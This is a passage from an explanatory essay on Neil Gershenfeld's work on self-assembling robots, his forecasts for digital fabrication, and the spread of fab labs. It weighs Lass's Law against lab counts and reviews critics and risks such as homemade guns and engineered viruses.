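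Smith and colleagues relied more on the design of the blocks to make assembly easier. A 3D printer or similar machine makes each block as a single piece spanning several 65-millimeter units, for example two by four. The robot lowers the block from above, and sloping surfaces guide it into position even if the robot is off by about three centimeters, or half a unit. A snap fit then locks the block until somebody releases it. Software converts a 3D drawing into units, looks for the largest blocks that fit, and works out an order in which every new block rests on something and the robot can reach it. The team built several objects about a meter in size, and the method also produced a small bench. The resolution is 65 millimeters, so curves come out stepped.

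None of these robots makes its own blocks, motors, chips, batteries or magnets. In the 2022 design, people soldered and glued the voxels. The robots replicate in the sense that one can assemble another working robot from modules, but the modules contain nearly everything that is hard to manufacture, whereas a cell makes its ribosomes from much simpler ingredients.

### Twenty years away

Gershenfeld describes this research as having four stages. In the first, computers control machines, as they have since 1952. In the second, machines make machines, so people go to a workshop to build a milling machine rather than to use one. In the third, assemblers put standard parts in place and can remove them again. In the fourth, the parts assemble themselves, as they do in biology.

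The order is plausible, but his predicted dates keep changing. In the center's first years, he told Discover that a personal fabricator, a printer-like box that could make almost anything, "may take five years" (Svitil, *Physicist Neil Gershenfeld*), which would have meant before 2010. In June 2005, The Economist reported that he expected advanced molecular machines on desktops within 20 years, according to Foresight Institute's *MIT's Gershenfeld*. In the Edge conversation, from around 2014, he predicted that everything in a fab lab would fit into one pocket-sized machine in another 20 years. By 2018, he described only a "many-year road map" to Cornell Alumni Magazine.

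These forecasts describe slightly different machines, but the deadlines for the first two have passed and neither machine exists. The nearest thing to a desktop molecular assembler is probably the benchtop DNA synthesizer, which builds molecules from four standard parts. However, it makes only DNA, and chemists had automated that process by the 1980s. The pocket-sized fabricator is due by about 2034, but it would be surprising if it arrived on time, because the center's 2025 robots build with blocks the size of a fist or larger.

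His forecast for the second stage was more modest. Around 2014 he gave it "maybe five years", and he said that such machines would still need bought-in parts like motors. Hobbyists were already doing this. By 2008 the RepRap project, which Adrian Bowyer started in England, had a 3D printer that made many of its own plastic parts. He seems not to have expected that most people would lose interest in it. Factories in Shenzhen began to sell good printers for a few hundred dollars, and building one became a hobby in itself.

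### Intelligence in the material

When Svitil asked whether machines would ever think, Gershenfeld at first declined to answer. He then compared the question to racing steam engines against horses, saying that people stopped caring who won once engines were much faster. He said he could make a strong argument that machines already thought, but that the question would become irrelevant.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Neil Gershenfeld* (2023), he estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second and said that supercomputers had matched it. He said manufacturing was much further behind biology, because a chip factory places about 10¹⁰ parts a second and a human body places about 10¹⁸. He concluded that building intelligence into materials had more potential, in things that grow, repair and rearrange themselves. He also thought the AI boom at the time was nearing its end.

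His figure for the brain is at the high end of estimates. You get that figure if a brain has 10¹⁵ connections that each carry a hundred signals a second, but most neurons fire far less often than that. In a 2020 survey for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith considered figures from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ and leaned toward the middle of the range.

The more serious problem is that operations per second don't measure intelligence. The Summit supercomputer in Tennessee passed 10¹⁷ in 2018, but it was no more intelligent than the simulations scientists ran on it. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters for each word and writes fifty words a second needs only about 10¹³ operations a second, a ten-thousandth of his figure for the brain. Speed limits how much a computer can do in a given time, but what it does depends on the program and, for a neural network, on the training.

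The manufacturing numbers are reasonable, though both are a little low. An adult makes roughly 300 grams of protein a day, or about 2 × 10¹⁹ amino acids a second. A large processor factory makes perhaps 2 × 10¹¹ transistors a second, so the ratio of a hundred million is about right. For flash memory, at perhaps 10¹³ cells a second, the ratio is only about two million.

But it's unclear what the ratio implies about intelligence, because most of the body's protein building is maintenance, replacing molecules that wear out within days, while a transistor stays in place and can switch billions of times a second for years. The gap does show that physics allows far faster assembly than any factory achieves, but not that engineers are about to close it. A robot that places one block a second would be about 10^19 times slower than the body.

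The forecast that AI would level off was wrong. Nothing special happens when a computer reaches the speed of a brain, and by the end of 2024 the largest training clusters could already run at about 10²⁰ operations a second. By December 2026 AI models were completing programming jobs that take a skilled person a day or more, and proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Gershenfeld had made a similar forecast earlier, in his 2015 essay "Really Good Hacks", where he argued that exponential growth usually meets its limits at about the time the public gets excited, and that AI had reached that point.

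His other claim, that computing and making things will merge, has held up better. He set it out in a 2019 essay, "Scaling", and his laboratory has since used advances in AI to pursue it. In *Speech to Reality* (2025), Alexander Htet Kyaw, Gershenfeld and two colleagues connected a language model and a 3D shape generator to a robot arm. When someone asks aloud for a stool, the arm assembles one from voxels within minutes.

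## How did fab labs spread, and what have they delivered?

Fab labs began with a class. The Center for Bits and Atoms had so many machines that learning to use them all through MIT's existing courses would have taken a lifetime, according to MIT News' *How MIT’s fab labs scaled around the world*. So Gershenfeld began to teach a single course, How to Make (Almost) Anything, intended for about ten research students. He recalls in *Personal Fabrication*, an essay on the site Writings by Ray Kurzweil, that about a hundred turned up on the first day and begged to get in.

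Sources disagree about when the class began. Pundita (2015), a blog, gives 1998, and Cornell Alumni Magazine gives 2001. The later date better fits Gershenfeld's account that he designed the class around the tools of the center, which opened in 2001. MIT didn't announce the center until that November, so the first full class may have been the one in fall 2002, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *How to Make (Almost) Anything* (2002) documents. He could have tried an earlier version on the Media Lab's machines, but 2001 is the safer date.

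Many of the students were not engineers. Kelly Dobson, an artist, built a sack to scream into that muffled and recorded the scream, then played it back at a more convenient time. Meejin Yoon, who later ran MIT's architecture department, made a dress to protect its wearer's personal space. When its sensors detected someone too close, stiff wires made the dress billow out. APS News' *Gershenfeld Hopes to Spearhead a Fab-ulous Revolution* (2006) also mentions a web browser for parrots.

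Gershenfeld says the students showed him what digital fabrication is good for, a question he hadn't asked. He concluded that people want to make what they can't buy at Walmart, things for a "market of one", and built his book *Fab* (2005) around this idea. In *A Customer Base of One*, Scientific American's reviewer liked the book but predicted, correctly so far, that most people would settle for what Walmart sells. The reviewer saw more promise in poor countries, where the right tool may be unavailable or too expensive.

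### A lab for the South End

The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires US federal agencies to show what their programs achieve. Gershenfeld says in the Edge conversation that the National Science Foundation told his center to measure its social impact, and that neither side knew how. He and his colleagues decided to give people the tools instead of telling them about the research.

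In December 2003 a team under Gershenfeld's colleague Sherry Lassiter set up the first fab lab at the South End Technology Center in Boston, which the activist Mel King ran. Gershenfeld had invited King to bring his kids to the lab at MIT, and King told him to bring the lab to the kids instead. A group of local girls soon used the fab lab to make things for a high-tech craft sale on a street corner.

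The usual description of a fab lab is two tons of equipment, costing about $100,000, in a few thousand square feet. It has:

- laser and knife cutters
- a small milling machine for precise parts and circuit boards
- a large milling machine for furniture
- 3D scanners and printers
- supplies for molding, casting and composites
- a bench for building electronics and programming small chips

The earliest labs were more modest. APS News put the cost at about $20,000 in 2006. In Make:'s *The Band Began to Play*, Gershenfeld recalls a $25,000 kit without a 3D printer, because printers were still too expensive and immature. Labs added large-format milling later, in response to demand.

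Gershenfeld had planned only one lab. But Ghanaians living near the South End asked for another, which opened in 2004 in Sekondi-Takoradi, on Ghana's coast, according to *How to Make Almost Anything* (Gershenfeld, 2012). By 2006 there were also labs in India, Norway and Costa Rica. Users in India made devices that test milk for freshness and contamination, and shepherds in northern Norway made a radio network to track their sheep. APS News reported that people in Ghana were still working on cheap solar power and a machine to process cassava.

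A project to make equipment for wireless Internet access is the best argument for a network of labs over separate workshops. People started it in the Boston lab, refined the design in Norway, tested it in South Africa and deployed it from Afghanistan. By 2012 it was covering its own costs in Kenya. Gershenfeld argues that none of these places had enough expertise to do it alone.

### A school without a campus

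In 2009 members of the network started the Fab Foundation, a nonprofit run by Lassiter that helps new labs open. The Fab Academy addressed the lack of further teaching for children in remote labs, who were learning more than any nearby school could build on.

Gershenfeld dislikes online courses promoted as having a million students, because those students sit alone at a screen without tools or company. Fab Academy students work in a group at a local lab with a mentor and machines. The groups share lectures and see each other's projects over a video system. When he asked friends at Educause, an association for technology in higher education, about accreditation, they asked where the school was. They had no procedure for a school spread across many places, and advised him to pretend. Students therefore document their skills in a portfolio, and he says nobody has ever asked who accredited it.

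The network also meets once a year, and the first meeting was in 2005. The 2026 meeting, FAB26, took place in the Boston area from July 26 to 31. Cambridge Day (2026) lists a talk called "How to Build a Nuclear Submarine" and a large sculpture for the Boston Public Library among the attractions. The organizers planned to end the week by unveiling the Fab Hub, the foundation's new headquarters near MIT. Gershenfeld wants it to bring advanced manufacturing to the public in a district of biotech offices where, he said, "ordinary people can't go in and do anything".

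### Lass's Law

Each new lab tended to inspire others, and the total doubled about every year and a half. This became known as Lass's Law, after Lassiter. If there was one lab at the end of 2003, the number *t* years later is

$$N(t) = 2^{\,t/1.5}$$

If the number of fab labs had doubled every 18 months from one lab at the end of 2003, there would have been 1,024 at the end of 2018. Cornell Alumni Magazine reported about 1,000 that year. The same rate gives about 41,000 labs by the end of 2026, while Gershenfeld's own page at the MIT Center for Bits and Atoms puts the number at "over 3000".

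Other counts help to date the slowdown. MIT Spectrum reported in 2019 that the number of labs was "approaching 2,000". *Fab labs* (Cruz, Hassan and Boudaoud, 2023) gives a count of six labs in 2004 and an estimated 2,000 in 2023.

| Year | Lass's Law (end of year) | Reported labs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 2 | 6 | Cruz and colleagues |
| 2012 | 64 | over 100 | Gershenfeld |
| 2018 | 1,024 | about 1,000 | Cornell Alumni Magazine |
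| 2019 | 1,600 | approaching 2,000 | MIT Spectrum |
| 2023 | 10,300 | 2,000 | Cruz and colleagues |
| 2023 | 10,300 | over 2,500 | MIT News |
| 2026 | 41,300 | over 3,000 | MIT Center for Bits and Atoms |

The number of fab labs grew from 1,000 to 3,000 in eight years, which is 1.6 doublings, or one every five years. If the 2019 number is right, the pace since then has been closer to one doubling every twelve years. The pandemic is a likely cause of the slowdown. Cheap 3D printers may also have contributed, since someone who owns one has less reason to visit a lab.

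In *Make:*, Gershenfeld counts 11.5 doublings over 20 years and calls the pace comparable to Moore's Law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The arithmetic is fine, but the average hides the fact that ten of those doublings had happened by 2018. He also writes that a single count is "no longer meaningful", because hackerspaces, minilabs and the like have blurred the definition of a fab lab. That is reasonable, but it weakens the case for a growth law, which depends on such a count.

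Gershenfeld takes his figures from the public directory Fablabs.io, whose home page, *What is a Fablab?*, gives a count of only 1,750 labs in more than 100 countries. That count is probably out of date, since the same page advertises courses for 2026. Labs register for free and maintain their own entries, so the directory omits labs that never signed up and may still list some that have closed.

*Wired* went much further in 2018, writing that if Lass's Law continued, there would be a million fab labs in roughly a decade and a trillion in thirty years. Those figures don't follow from the law. At its rate, 1,000 labs would become about 100,000 in ten years and a billion in thirty. *Wired*'s figures require the number of labs to double every year. To reach a million by 2028, the network would now have to grow more than three-hundredfold in two years.

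### What comes out of the labs

Teaching seems to be the labs' main activity. CSCCE's *Fab Lab Network*, a profile by a center that studies scientific communities, reports that the network has 400 core members, 40% of them educators and 20% students. These members are active in the organized network, so visitors to a typical lab may be a different mix. But Gershenfeld has said that the labs' most important product, for now, is the act of making.

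How much people learn in a fab lab depends a lot on the teacher. Paulo Blikstein, who put fab labs into schools while at Stanford, described a "keychain syndrome" in 2013. Pupils who had learned to laser-cut a keychain were happy to keep making them, and teachers had to push them to try anything harder. Gershenfeld points to former students such as Manu Prakash, who designed a 50-cent microscope, millions of which are now in use. But these students were already at MIT, so their careers are poor evidence of what people learn in a village lab.

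Gershenfeld cites a Danish fab lab that counted a thousand new jobs and €300 million in turnover over ten years, and he suggests multiplying those figures by the number of labs. The lab did the count itself, and it presumably included firms that would have existed anyway. Multiplying the figures is a bigger problem, because a ten-year-old lab that specializes in starting businesses is very untypical. In a network that doubles every year and a half, half the labs are less than eighteen months old.

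The workshops themselves are hard to run as businesses. TechShop, an American chain that rented out similar tools to paying members, closed all ten of its US locations without warning in November 2017 and went bankrupt. Many fab labs belong to schools, cities or charities, which protects them from market pressure but leaves them dependent on those institutions' budgets.

Local production isn't automatically cleaner either. In 2015 Jeremy Faludi and colleagues compared the environmental impact of two 3D printers and a milling machine making plastic parts. How heavily a machine was used mattered more than its type, because a lightly used machine can still draw power while idle and the impact of building it is spread over fewer parts. The study covered only three machines and did not examine fab labs, but a community workshop usually can't keep its machines as busy as a factory can.

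Gershenfeld has argued that a large milling machine, at "just thousands of dollars", would pay for itself if it replaced ten purchases from IKEA. Each piece would have to save several hundred dollars, before counting wood or labor, and a sheet of good plywood can cost as much as a finished IKEA bookcase. The machine makes more sense for someone who wants a bookcase that IKEA doesn't sell, which was his original point.

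### Barcelona's forty years

Barcelona took the economic argument furthest. At the network's 2014 meeting there, Mayor Xavier Trias started a forty-year countdown to the date by which the city aims to produce what it consumes. (MIT News dates this to 2013, which doesn't fit the 2054 deadline.) Youth unemployment in the city was about 50 percent, and the chief architect, Vicente Guallart, planned a fab lab for every district. Designs would cross borders as data while materials stayed in the city.

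The city chose a building in Ciutat Meridiana, a poor district, for one of the first of these labs, but residents were using it as a food bank. They occupied it in protest, and the city had to negotiate, Adrian Smith of the University of Sussex wrote in *The Guardian* in 2015. Trias lost office that year.

Forty-nine cities and regions had made similar pledges by 2023, including Boston, Cambridge and Somerville. Barcelona is twelve years into its forty-year pledge, and most of what it consumes still comes from elsewhere. It can't literally meet the goal for food, because it has about 60 square meters of land per resident, streets and buildings included, while the world uses roughly 2,000 square meters of cropland per person. Manufactured goods are a better target, but Gershenfeld told MIT Spectrum that fab labs couldn't yet make integrated circuits or precision bearings. In 2026 he told Cambridge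 Day that he had begun to work on urban self-sufficiency, and added, "It's not utopian. It's not free."

### The critics, two of them brothers

Evgeny Morozov made the political objection in "Making It", a 2014 essay in *The New Yorker*. He compared the makers to the Arts and Crafts movement of around 1900, which started as a protest against factory work and dwindled into a hobby for people with leisure. He also compared them to the computer hackers of the 1970s, who hoped that personal computers would weaken large institutions. Morozov thinks that handing out tools changes little unless people also organize to change the institutions around them.

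This is a good objection to Gershenfeld in particular, because his favorite argument is that fab labs will follow the path of the personal computer. Computers reached almost everyone, but a few companies came to control much of what people do with them. Gershenfeld makes nearly the same complaint about connected devices that depend on a distant company's servers.

According to Shareable, the novelist Bruce Sterling asked makers what happens to the people who make things now. Gershenfeld answers that mass production will survive for goods that everybody needs in the same form, while new markets open for things that ten or a thousand people want. He compares this to music, where small audiences became worth serving once distribution was cheap. This plausibly explains what consumers gain, but it won't reassure many factory workers.

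His brothers had been raising such points at home. Joel Cutcher-Gershenfeld studies labor relations, and Alan Gershenfeld runs a company that makes educational video games. When Neil gave talks about the road to the replicator, he says, audiences clapped while his brothers groaned, "because they know what went wrong in the first digital revolutions". The three wrote *Designing Reality* (2017) in alternating chapters. Neil wrote about the technology, and his brothers argued that digital fabrication will leave many people behind, as computers and the Internet did, unless governments and schools plan for equal access. Neil's agent and publisher both loved the book but told him to drop his co-authors.

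Gershenfeld kept his brothers' chapters and has since moved some way toward their view. In Make magazine, he gives his 2005 self a C for vision and says the technology turned out to be easier than building organizations that can keep up with it. But he still holds that people with the means to make things may not need a job to buy them. His brothers' chapters should make readers doubt that claim most, since a person without a job also has to pay for materials, rent and food.

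### Goo, guns and viruses

Gershenfeld isn't very worried about most of the harm these machines might do, whether deliberate or accidental. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described "gray goo", self-copying machines that multiply until they have consumed the Earth's resources. Gershenfeld replies that the assemblers now in development need materials that don't occur in nature and an outside source of power. This is true of his laboratory's robots, which can't make their own motors or magnets.

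He takes homemade weapons only slightly more seriously. By 2012 an amateur had printed the regulated part of an AR-15 rifle. Two of Gershenfeld's students had scanned luggage locks in the lab's CT machine, worked out the master key that American airport security uses, and made working copies in three ways. Some of the intelligence analysts and military leaders he briefed wanted controls like those on color laser printers, which print tiny yellow dots that identify the machine. He answered that hurting people is "already a well-met market demand", and that an agreement among the few companies that make the core of a laser printer covers that industry, whereas anyone can build a 3D printer from common parts.

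That last argument is stronger in the United States than in countries where guns are scarce. In Japan in 2022, a man killed former prime minister Shinzo Abe with a homemade gun. But he made it with metal pipes and tape, so restricting digital fabrication wouldn't have stopped him.

Biology worries Gershenfeld more. In a 2023 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said a fab lab could become a biology lab in which someone makes a virus. He has helped bring the two kinds of lab closer by planning a course with the geneticist George Church, How to Grow Almost Anything, in which fab labs make the equipment for bio labs and then teach biotechnology in them. As a safeguard, he favors openness and community over control. This approach has some merit, since a careless beginner in a shared lab has mentors to notice mistakes, and a ban might push the same person to work in a garage.

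But openness doesn't expose someone who works in secret, and even a close community can fail to notice what one of its members is doing. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked around colleagues every day at an army biodefense laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

Gershenfeld's reasoning about printers also supports control in this case. Control works when a product comes from a few suppliers, and most laboratories buy their synthetic DNA from a limited number of companies, many of which check orders for dangerous sequences. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used AI to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins, and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. After an update, the software caught about 97% of those most likely to work. Screening is therefore a real obstacle for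 someone working alone who has to order DNA, but a fab lab that could build its own DNA synthesizer would remove it.
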